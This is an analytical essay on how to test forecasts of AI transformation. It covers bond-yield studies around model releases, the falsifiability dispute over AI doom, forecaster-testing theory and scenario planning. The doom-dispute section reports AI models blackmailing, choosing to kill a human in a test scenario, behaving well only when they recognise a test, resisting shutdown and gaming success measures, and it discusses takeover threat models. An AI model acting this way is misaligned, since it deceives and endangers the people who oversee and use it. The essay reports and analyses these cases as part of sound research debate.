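The same model gives different bond prices for the two-sided forecaster (45% collapse, 10% ordinary decade, 45% explosive growth) and the trend forecaster (5/90/5) in the bet against the middle. Suppose a bond pays $1, adjusted for inflation, in ten years. With risk aversion of one, that dollar is worth half as much if explosive growth has made people twice as rich, 0.83 as much after ten years of ordinary growth at 1.9%, and nothing if everyone is dead. If collapse means extinction, the two-sided forecaster's average is 0.45 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.83 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.31. Discounting for impatience at 1% a year lowers the bond's price to 28 cents, which implies a real return of 13.6% a year.

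| Forecaster | Ten-year real rate if collapse means extinction | Ten-year real rate if collapse leaves people a third poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Trend (5/90/5) | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Two-sided (45/10/45) | 13.6% | 1.2% |

The result reverses in the right-hand column. If people expect to be alive but a third poorer, they expect a dollar to be worth 1.5 times as much to them as it is now, so they save more and the real rate falls. Chow and colleagues draw the same distinction between extinction and disasters that people survive, which economists generally think lower real rates. Their argument therefore applies to a forecast of utopia or extinction, but not to one where the dystopia is mass poverty.

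Even when both extremes raise the real interest rate, it is almost impossible to tell from the rate which one investors expect. Chow and colleagues modelled a future in which AI arrives at some uncertain date and then either speeds up growth or kills everyone. When they raised the chance of extinction from 0% to 100%, the 30-year real rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

### Would people who expect doom save less?

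Some people doubt that anyone who expected extinction would really borrow and spend. A losing card player does best by assuming that the next cards could still save the game, since otherwise it is lost anyway. By the same reasoning, someone who expects extinction should plan for the futures in which it doesn't happen, because only then would their debts come due, and they would be poor if they had spent everything.

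The comparison is not quite right, because only the final result of a card game counts, whereas a holiday this year is worth having even if nobody survives next year. People in the model do plan for survival, but they give it less weight as it becomes less likely.

The objection is stronger as a claim about how people behave. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on whether fear of extinction affects saving, so most of their evidence concerns individual deaths. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on a threat to everyone is weaker: across 19 countries in the 1980s, saving tended to be lower where people thought nuclear war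 was more likely. A medical diagnosis is also a much firmer reason to change one's plans than a forecast about AI.

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin adds the condition that people who expect to die don't want to leave money to anyone. That matters for people with Huntington's disease but hardly for extinction, which would kill the heirs too.

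People who expect doom may also want money now to prevent it. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who think AI is coming soon should borrow to pay for safety research, and this borrowing would push rates up just as a spending spree would. But a few worried people can't move the price of US government debt unless they control a great deal of money. They could bet that rates will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to collect, which wouldn't happen if everyone died within three seconds, as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

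### Low rates in 2022

Chow and colleagues tested the other half of their argument, that expected growth raises real rates, with forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters that covers 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth over the next ten years to be one percentage point higher, the real rate on inflation-linked bonds was about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where the researchers estimated real rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond rates, the difference was only 0.19 points.

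Both results have the sign the theory predicts, but expected growth explained only about a quarter of the variation in the first sample and about 1% in the second. The researchers also compared changes in growth forecasts with changes in real rates. On average, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a 0.53-point rise in the real rate. If that held for a jump from 2% to 30% growth, the real rate would rise by about 15 points instead of 28. Nobody knows whether it would hold, because the main estimates leave out cases in which forecasts moved by more than half a point between surveys.

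Either figure would be easy to notice, and real rates were low when the 2023 post appeared. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in autumn 2021. The researchers' model gave a 30-year rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, 5.9% with a 45% chance of it by 2043, and about 9% with a 50% chance by 2032. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make money by betting on higher rates.

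Like reciprocal scoring, this comparison shows only how far a forecaster disagrees with other people, in this case bond investors, who may be wrong. Low rates also aren't evidence against moderate claims about AI. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but was still within historical norms. He thought this ruled out the possibility that investors were very confident of 30% growth any time soon. But he said 5% growth, though astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

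### Bond yields around AI releases

Real rates also depend on government debt, ageing populations and central banks, so it is difficult to tell how much of their level is due to AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked instead at how bond yields changed when investors got news about AI. A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until the government repays it, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

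Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if each release had made investors think either extreme was more likely. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had already seen some of the models.

Yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the falls. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around them. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of such an extreme result by chance was about 4% for a window of 15 trading days on either side and 13% for a window of 30. A second test, which shifted the yields in time instead of reshuffling the releases, gave weaker results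 (8% and 15%). The finding is therefore reasonably strong for the shorter window and weak for the longer one, and it comes from only 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025, when many of the windows overlapped.

The researchers then judged whether each release was good news about the pace of AI by checking whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved nearer or further away in the days around it. The forecast moved nearer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17, and the corrected probability that chance would produce that fall was 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. Yields moved little around the other 13.

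If faster progress lowers yields, they should have risen around those 13 releases, but they didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist by 2040, the forecast rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases and by 1.3 points around the 17.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", found something similar using the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, roughly what a 10% chance of extinction over a decade would produce. But its changes in the three-day windows around AI releases added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they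 call the rest a puzzle. Three-day windows would miss much of a movement that begins two weeks before a release, but these results don't suggest that AI news pushed rates up.

### What the model makes of the fall

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the equation above to turn the change in yields into a change in beliefs. They looked at real rates for periods starting at least ten years ahead, when AI might have changed the economy, and found that the average release lowered them by 0.098 points compared with other dates. Their δ is the yearly chance of any event after which money no longer matters. That could be extinction, or an abundance so complete that nobody needs money, so δ itself covers both extremes. They set risk aversion at two. Leaving uncertainty aside, the change in the rate is then

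change in δ + 2 × change in g = −0.098.

If the whole change came from growth, investors cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points per release. If it all came from δ, they cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The first figure is half the second because a risk aversion of two doubles the effect of each point of growth. With a risk aversion of one, the figures would be equal. The equation also allows any mixture of the two, so a release could have raised expected growth by 0.05 points if it also lowered the estimated yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.198 points.

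Greater investor uncertainty about long-run growth does not seem to explain the fall in rates. Such uncertainty would add up over time, so rates should have fallen more at longer maturities, but Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern.

They also checked whether extreme outcomes alone could explain the price changes. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction. A change in the probability of extinction should therefore move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. But the ratio rose at long maturities around the releases, so investors must have changed their minds about something else as well, possibly inflation.

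The size of the changes is also a problem. At 0.098 percentage points per release, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points over 30 releases. Unless it kept rising between releases, it must have started at 2.93% or higher, and a yearly chance of 2.93% adds up to 59% over 30 years. It is hard to believe that investors expected anything like that in late 2022, when real rates were so low that Chow and colleagues took them as evidence of the opposite. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the magnitudes may seem surprisingly large and that some of the model's assumptions are implausible.

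The paper's conclusion has changed more than its findings. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version, circulated in July 2025. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the abstract of a later version that September and answered the question in its title with "No". The abstract of the July 2026 version ends by suggesting that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Both readings can be true. Yields would hardly react to model releases if investors thought AI was unimportant, but under the simple model the direction of the reaction means that investors came to expect less growth or fewer extreme outcomes.

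### Other reasons for yields to fall

Yields could also fall while investors become more optimistic about growth, and economists have proposed at least three ways this might happen.

In the first case, the result depends on who owns the wealth. If AI enriches shareholders and lowers the wages of the people whose saving determines bond prices, those workers will expect to consume less and will save more, even as the economy booms. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca that models this. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, and the real rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. But in Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and one-year rates rise to between 10%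 and 16%.

Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in their first post and thought it would matter less. Bond prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so the views of the newly rich would dominate. Chow and colleagues also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everybody.

The second explanation also concerns the rich, who save a larger share of their income than other people. If AI makes them richer, they will invest more, partly in safe assets such as government bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. Unlike the first explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to expect to be poorer.

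In the third, AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax and make the debt easier to repay, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi could partly test this one, because the price of insurance against a US government default should then have fallen around the releases. Instead, it followed much the same path as around random dates.

There are also reasons to doubt that growth raises interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) contains the objection that "economic growth" isn't one thing. Chow and colleagues themselves list some exceptions. If AI keeps inventing goods that people want, an extra dollar may stay valuable to them however rich they become, so they would have as much reason to save as before. The same is true if people care mainly about how much they have compared with others.

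Even the officials who set US interest rates disagree about the direction of the natural rate. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who raised his estimate of the rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to lower costs and inflation, which implies a lower natural rate.

### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found a pattern that none of these theories clearly predicts. Nearly all the releases in the original study were closed models, whose developers keep the trained model to themselves. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, bringing the sample to 24 closed and 23 open releases. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields fell by about 0.1 points for closed models and rose by about 0.1 points for open ones.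 Across all 47 releases, the net effect was roughly zero.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved similarly around both kinds of release, so news about the pace of AI can't easily explain the difference. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, or that companies will have to borrow more to run their own systems. The release dates may also have coincided with unrelated market news, and Björkegren warns that the sample is small. In some tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

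The two studies also disagree about which releases matter. Andrews and Farboodi emphasise the difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts nearer and those that pushed them back, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference between the two groups. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models, yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts nearer, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

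### Choosing the theory in advance

In January 2023, someone who predicted utopia or extinction could have used Chow and colleagues' argument to say that long-term real rates would rise as AI improved. The fall in rates around model releases would then have counted against the prediction. By 2026 the same person could cite Maresca's second model and say they had expected rates to fall. With enough theories to choose from, any movement in bond prices fits the forecast, which makes it as untestable as a forecast with no date.

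To avoid this, a forecaster can choose the theory before seeing the data. Someone who accepts the original argument might predict that, for at least 15 of the next 20 major releases, the 20-year real yield will be higher 15 trading days after the release than 15 trading days before it. If rises and falls were equally likely and the windows didn't overlap, that result would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

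Adding a prediction on which the theories disagree would help. In the model where rates fall because of who owns the wealth, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20% a year. If AI is making government debt safer, the cost of insuring against a US default should fall.

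## Is falsifiability the right demand to make?

If someone chooses a theory of interest rates only after seeing where rates went, no bond price could contradict their forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that such a claim wasn't science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in the 1930s, he argued that scientific statements are the ones that data could reject. "All swans are white" is scientific because a single black swan would refute it. American courts have since used this idea, falsifiability, to decide what schools may teach as science and which expert witnesses a jury may hear.

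We can justify giving such forecasts little weight without defining science. Evidence should change our trust in a forecast according to the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the forecast is right divided by its probability if a rival is right. If every possible observation is equally likely either way, the ratio is always 1, and no evidence can count for or against the forecast. Someone who is 90% sure of it must therefore have been 90% sure before seeing any evidence.

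A forecast that no observation bears on isn't necessarily false, because no observation bears on its denial either. Popper's standard of falsifiability is also too strict for most forecasts worth scoring. A forecast that gives 45% to collapse, 10% to an ordinary decade and 45% to explosive growth rules nothing out, so no result could refute it, but an ordinary decade would earn it a terrible score. Popper conceded that probability statements were "impervious to strict falsification". It is more sensible to require only that some result people will be able to observe is less likely if the forecast is right than if a named rival is right.

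### The dispute over AI doom

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accused the best-known predictors of AI catastrophe of failing even this demand. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours. Once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. (Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer.)

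Barnett and colleagues call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They don't ask for evidence from a superintelligence itself, since none exists. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be trying to poison everyone.

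The more strongly a theory of AI doom predicted a disaster by now, the more the lack of one should count against it. Suppose that at the start of 2023 somebody gave even odds to a doom theory and to a rival theory under which such a disaster is practically impossible. The table shows the probability they should give the doom theory after four years without a disaster.

| What the doom theory implies | Chance of no disaster in four years | Belief in the theory afterwards |
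|---|---|---|
| Disaster only once superintelligence exists | 100% | 50% |
| A 1% risk every year | 96% | 49% |
| A 10% risk every year | 66% | 40% |
| A 50% risk every year | 6% | 6% |

Yudkowsky and Soares hold a theory like the one in the first row, so the quiet years are not evidence against it. The absence of plots is only slightly more informative. S.K., who answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, argues that no current AI could survive without people or take over from them, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now.

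A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the cookies barely help tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is again about 1). People trust the colleague because they have eaten each other's baking for thousands of years and have seldom been poisoned. No such record exists for superintelligences, and the two sides disagree about what to assume without one.

However, if friendly behaviour can't count against a theory, unfriendly behaviour shouldn't count much in its favour. On the book's website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases from 2025 and earlier. They include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, several models choosing to kill a human in an invented scenario, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases "look just like what the 'alien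 drives' theory predicts", and contrast this with the theory that AIs are easy to make nice.

If so, the theory was testable. Suppose such cases had a 90% chance of appearing by late 2025 under this theory and a 30% chance under the rival theory. Seeing them should raise someone's belief in alien drives from 50% to 75%. Seeing none would have had a probability of 10% under the first theory and 70% under the rival, and should have lowered the belief to about 13%. Raising the belief when cases appear is justified only if one would have lowered it had none appeared.

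### Testable against whom?

Barnett and colleagues object to the list for a different reason. They argue that all of these behaviours are human, since Hitler was a real person, so the cases fit a theory of "human drives" better. That introduces a third theory, and the same evidence may separate one pair of theories but not another. The invented probabilities below show how this works.

| Theory | Chance of blackmail, cheating and the like | Chance of harmful behaviour that no human would show |
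|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 90% | 60% |
| Human-like drives | 90% | 10% |
| Easy to make AIs nice | 30% | 10% |

On these numbers, blackmail is three times as likely under alien drives as under the theory that niceness is easy, but it doesn't distinguish alien drives from human-like ones. Only the last column does that. S.K. suggests some behaviours that might fit there, such as the spiral-obsessed persona that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed, and adds that human drives would be little comfort anyway, given what Germans did under the Nazis. The behaviours S.K. cites are evidence for something unlike us, but an obsession with spirals isn't obviously a step towards killing people.

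A forecast is therefore testable only relative to a rival that predicts something different. Yudkowsky has done well compared with people who thought powerful AI was centuries away, but his view and that of people who expected powerful AI and no catastrophe have hardly been tested against each other. If no observation so far favors either of two views, the complaint of unfalsifiability applies equally to both. An undated forecast that something will happen still has one advantage over a forecast that it never will, because no finite wait can conclusively refute the undated one.

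### Sure of the end, unsure of the path

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a theory doesn't have to predict the intermediate steps. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page on the book's website, they point out that a person playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

This is a sound reply to anyone who says that an unpredictable path makes the end unpredictable. Nobody can predict the second in which a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. Our confidence about both the atom and Stockfish, though, comes from earlier cases that ran to the end. Physicists have measured the decay of many atoms, and Stockfish has beaten people many times. Both theories also make predictions about the path. About half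 of a large batch of atoms should decay in the first minute, and Stockfish should usually be ahead well before checkmate.

The chess analogy also covers only half of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write that smarter AIs are more likely to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". We know that Stockfish is steering toward checkmate, but the dispute over AI is mostly about where it will steer, and a record of chess victories is not evidence about that.

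On the destination, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI's mature preferences practically impossible to predict but "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, much as a lottery player can't name the winning number but can be confident that it's on somebody else's ticket. The comparison works if training picks preferences more or less blindly. They support this with the example of evolution, which produced people who like ice cream although nobody could have predicted it.

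Barnett and colleagues think that training shapes an AI far more directly than evolution shapes an animal. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the method used to train AI, adjusts every parameter in the network directly. They consider it closer to how a brain learns, and they argue that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will quite predictably condemn it too. S.K. replies that people brought up to condemn extramarital sex have it anyway.

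### What each side would have to predict

This is a disagreement about how closely an AI's behaviour follows its training, which researchers can measure in today's systems. The essay *Alignment will happen by default* describes the classic story, in which stronger optimisation makes an AI value things that people don't. Its writer, who expects AIs to keep doing what people intend, observes instead that developers keep applying more optimisation and the models keep getting smarter while remaining "really nice and somewhat naive".

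The two sides could turn this into a forecast. Outsiders would write a set of test situations that developers never see, and measure how often each new generation of models does something seriously harmful. Suppose Yudkowsky's side gives a 70% chance that the rate will rise over the next three generations, and the optimists give 20%. If it rises, someone who started at even odds should now give Yudkowsky's side a 78% chance of being right. If it doesn't, they should give it 27%.

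As S.K. notes, a model may recognise a test and behave well because of it. If Yudkowsky's side expects that, it can't assign a 70% probability to a rise, and the test tells us much less. The sides could agree to count only behaviour that the model had no reason to think anyone was checking. They would have to agree before seeing the results, because otherwise good behaviour could always be dismissed as pretence.

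Barnett and colleagues need to make predictions too. They think the most plausible risks have precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users or gaming the measure of success, so a serious harm of a new kind would count against their view. They also expect a long middle period when AIs can resist control in some circumstances but are too weak to take over, and they expect developers to find and fix problems during it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that fixes made before superintelligence have to work on the first try afterwards. If developers corrected an AI that resisted being shut down, and the problem returned in a stronger form in its successors, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. If the problem did not return as models grew much more capable, that would favour their critics, although it wouldn't show what happens once an AI is strong enough to take over.

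Unfalsifiability is therefore a stronger objection to the confidence of the doom forecast than to the forecast itself. Lawfare's review of the book lists three open questions on which the forecast depends: how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Someone who is 90% sure of the pessimistic answer to the first question, and 90% sure of the pessimistic answer to the second if the first is right, should be only 81% sure of both. Near-certainty about the outcome requires near-certainty at every step, and so far there is much evidence on only the first question.

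A much lower probability could still justify caution. S.K. imagines a two-sided forecast, with a 20% chance that superintelligence commits genocide and an 80% chance that it creates utopia, and argues that building it would be a bad idea until the risk was negligible. Someone who rejects this forecast needs a reason to think 20% is too high, and the objection that it can't be tested doesn't provide one.

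### A forecaster who knows nothing

Even if both sides made falsifiable predictions, that wouldn't show that either of them knew anything. The economists Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) proved in *Falsifiability* that a forecaster who knows nothing can accept a demand for falsifiable theories as readily as an expert can.

The simplest case, from their 2008 working paper, involves a tester called Alice, a possible expert called Bob, and an urn of coloured balls. Alice doesn't know the mix of colours and will pay Bob to tell her, but he may not know it either. To guard against bluffing, she follows Popper and requires him to declare at least one colour impossible. She then draws one ball, and if it is a colour he ruled out, he pays a penalty.

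Say there are ten colours, the fee is $10 and the penalty is $90. If Bob has seen inside the urn, he names the rarest colour. It makes up at most a tenth of the balls, so his expected penalty is at most $9 and he expects to gain at least $1.

Bob will sign the contract even if he has seen nothing, because he can choose the colour at random. Olszewski and Sandroni assume that he is an extreme pessimist who judges every plan by its worst outcome. If he plans to name green, the worst outcome is a green ball and a loss of $80, so he should not sign with that plan. If he chooses at random, there is only a one in ten chance that he names the colour Alice draws, so he expects to gain $1 whatever the urn contains.

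A stricter demand doesn't help. Suppose Bob must rule out five colours. An expert who finds that the ten colours are equally common has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so Alice must raise the fee to at least $45 to be sure of attracting him. A guesser who picks five colours at random also has a 50% chance of paying, whatever is in the urn. A contract that attracts the expert even when his knowledge is useless will therefore also attract someone who knows nothing.

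More data doesn't help either, even if Alice can keep checking forever. Suppose each observation is a yes or a no. Bob picks a random sequence of ten and predicts that the first ten observations won't match it. He does the same with a sequence of eleven for the next eleven observations, twelve for the twelve after that, and so on. His theory always forbids something that could still happen, so it meets Popper's demand. But the chance that the data will ever match a forbidden sequence is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 and so on, which adds up to 1/512. If Alice raises the penalty, Bob can lower that chance by starting with longer sequences.

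A technology forecast can be falsifiable but useless. For example, "US growth in 2036 will not be exactly 6.4%" is falsifiable and very probably true, but it doesn't help anyone.

Other rules share the weakness of Popper's. Olszewski and Sandroni show that, under some technical conditions, no contract that rewards a theory only for fitting later data can screen out uninformed forecasters. Contracts based on ordinary statistical tests, such as calibration, also fail. The Brier score alone has the same limitation, because a forecaster who always says 50% scores as well on a fair coin as the best expert.

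### Better tests for one forecaster

Olszewski and Sandroni did find a contract that works, using Popper's swans. Suppose Bob's theory is that each swan has a 90% chance of being white. On that theory, the chance of seeing at least 44 white swans before one of another colour is about 1%. Alice pays him a small fee in advance and charges a much larger penalty if that happens. An expert accepts because he knows the risk is about 1%, but a pessimist who knows nothing refuses. However he randomises among theories, some run of white swans is long enough that nearly all the theories he might have picked would fail when it ended.

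This proves that refuting theories can do something that confirming them can't, but the test is hardly practical. It catches a bluffer only if the data take that one form, and it deters only people who plan for the worst case.

Other economists have changed the assumptions. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that falsifiability does expose worthless theories if the real expert can learn more. In the urn example, an expert who could find out something about the coming draw would run less risk than one in ten, so Alice could cut the fee to $5. The guesser would then expect to lose $4 and would stay away. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) requires the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An ignorant expert can't manipulate this test if the theories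 belong to a class that people can learn from data, but no such test exists without that restriction.

*Claim Validation* (2014) deals with a forecaster who never accepts that the evidence is sufficient. Such a forecaster can avoid rejection by declining to say that swans are probably white, even after seeing a million white swans. Forecasters can be tested if they must treat well-supported claims as probably true.

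The last two conditions would improve the argument over AI doom. Yudkowsky and Soares could name a date by which their theory will yield a sharp prediction. They could also say how long, and in what circumstances, AIs would have to behave well to persuade them that a training method works. Their critics could say how many failures would persuade them that it doesn't.

### Two forecasters on the same questions

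Alice's easier option is to hire two experts. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a simple test, based on reputation, that identifies which of two experts knows the true probabilities. The tester needs no prior knowledge of those probabilities and can fix the test's length in advance.

The method multiplies the probabilities that each expert gave to what happened, then compares the two products. This is equivalent to comparing total log scores. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The informed expert says 70% before every toss and the guesser says 50%. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the data are about 3,700 times as likely under the expert's forecasts as under the guesser's. If the coin had been fair, both would have said 50% and the test couldn't have told them apart, but Alice would have lost nothing by listening to the guesser.

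Choosing forecasts at random no longer protects a bluffer when he is compared with a rival who knows the odds. When he faces only Alice, he just has to avoid being contradicted by the data. Against the rival, he also has to match the rival's forecasts, which he can't do without knowing what the rival knows.

The result assumes that one of the two experts knows the true odds, which is often not the case in real disputes. If neither does, the comparison still produces a winner, who may only be less ignorant or luckier. The comparison also needs many questions on which the experts differ. The 2022 tournament on existential risk ran into this problem, since the experts and the superforecasters did about equally well on the early questions.

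Even so, asking for falsifiable claims is a much weaker demand than asking two people to put probabilities on the same list of claims. A forecast of 6.4% growth meets the first demand, but the second immediately shows that the forecast is uninformative, because the rival will also give it about 99% and neither person will gain anything.

### Scenarios as preparation

Scenario planners explore a range of alternative futures instead of predicting one, an approach Andy Hines and Peter Bishop recommend in *Thinking about the Future* (2006). On this view, a scenario succeeds if it helps the people who work through it make better decisions, even if nothing in it ever happens, so it should not be graded for accuracy.

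Much of the tradition's reputation comes from its use at the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work there in the 1970s, described that work in two 1985 articles in the *Harvard Business Review*. He wanted to change how managers saw their business, because he thought a forecast they didn't understand would not change what they did. His group had shown managers scenarios of an oil supply crisis before October 1973, when the price of oil began to rise from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12.

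Arie de Geus, another Shell planner, told a similar story in the same magazine in 1988. In 1985, with oil at about $28 a barrel, the planners asked managers to imagine it had fallen to $15 and work out what they, their competitors and governments would do. Many managers thought the idea far-fetched. By April 1986 oil was at about $10, and de Geus believed that having already thought about cheap oil helped the company react.

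These stories come from Shell's own planners and leave out the scenarios that prepared managers for things that never happened. We also can't test how Shell would have done in 1986 without the exercise. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared a small sample of companies in two British industries and found mixed results.

Experiments give some support. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that people who worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges when they estimated uncertain quantities, which is useful because most people's ranges are too narrow. He thought scenarios correct one bias with another, because a detailed story seems more likely than it should, and this makes overconfident people take other outcomes seriously. In an experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), scenario planning made management students less influenced by how a problem was worded and improved their decisions.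 But the students were working on a classroom case, so no later events could show whether they had chosen well.

Schoemaker made use of the same bias that led Tetlock's experts to give the branches of a question probabilities adding up to well over 1. The two findings are compatible because scenarios can improve the forecasts of someone who was too sure of one outcome and worsen those of someone whose odds were already reasonable.

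Under the planners' defence, the claim that needs testing is "This exercise will help you to decide better", which is itself a forecast. Researchers could randomly assign some teams to a scenario exercise and others to the same number of hours of ordinary planning, then put them all through a simulated crisis and compare their losses. They could also check whether people's 90% ranges contain the true answer closer to 90% of the time after the exercise. There is surprisingly little evidence of this kind for a method that companies and governments have used for half a century.

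### When a scenario becomes a forecast

A scenario becomes a forecast when someone uses it to argue that something is likely. Wack used scenarios this way at Shell, where planners argued that oil could stay cheap and plentiful only if several very improbable things, which he called miracles, happened together. He also looked for "predetermined" events, such as a flood that must reach the lower Ganges a few days after heavy rain upstream. His most celebrated scenarios worked partly because they contained a good forecast that business as usual was very unlikely to last.

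Spending money can also imply a minimum probability. Suppose a government pays $1 billion for a measure that would fully prevent a $50 billion loss in one scenario and has no other benefit. The spending makes sense only if the scenario's probability is above 2%. A plan that works reasonably well in every scenario doesn't depend on such a number, and a cheap rehearsal barely does. Listeners can check whether a recommendation depends on a forecast by asking whether the speaker would still make it if the scenario's probability were 0.01% instead of 20%. If not, the speaker is relying on a forecast and ought to state it.

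One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. As an illustration of how a superintelligence might defeat people, it needs no probability, and its details could all be wrong without hurting the argument. But the book's title is a conditional forecast with almost no room for doubt, and the story can't count as evidence for it. (The writers of AI 2027, a scenario from 2025, also published estimates of when its main steps might happen, and those can be scored.)

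The defence that forecasts help people prepare also fits "utopia or dystopia" badly. A company that planned only for the end of scarcity and the end of humanity would have no plan for a decade in which AI raised growth by a percentage point or two and eliminated some jobs. Wack included business as usual among his scenarios even though he thought it would take miracles. Planners who think an ordinary decade is just as unlikely can still include it and explain what unlikely events it would require.

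## How should today's claims about AI transformation be read?

Most famous claims about AI from 2025 and 2026 include a part people can check, but that part is often not the one that became famous.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any person, and by September it has one that does AI research better than any person. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI has replaced humanity by 2035 and kept only genomes and brain scans as a record, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

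AI 2027 has two endings that resemble a forecast of utopia or dystopia, but they don't cover every outcome, since both start from superhuman AI in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story one of many possible futures and introduce the endings without odds. The race ending is easiest to score as a conditional forecast. If some company builds an AI that outdoes every human AI researcher, and nobody slows down, what is the chance that world population will have fallen by at least a tenth by the end of 2035? If the condition comes true and the population doesn't fall that much by then, that counts against the ending.

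In November 2025 the writers added a note saying that 2027, the date in the title, had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The two can differ because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but not decades earlier. Someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2029. One of the writers, commenting on a sceptic's post called *My AI predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. That implies about a 20% chance of events moving that fast or faster. If they move more slowly, a 20% forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.08.

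### Claims that have come due

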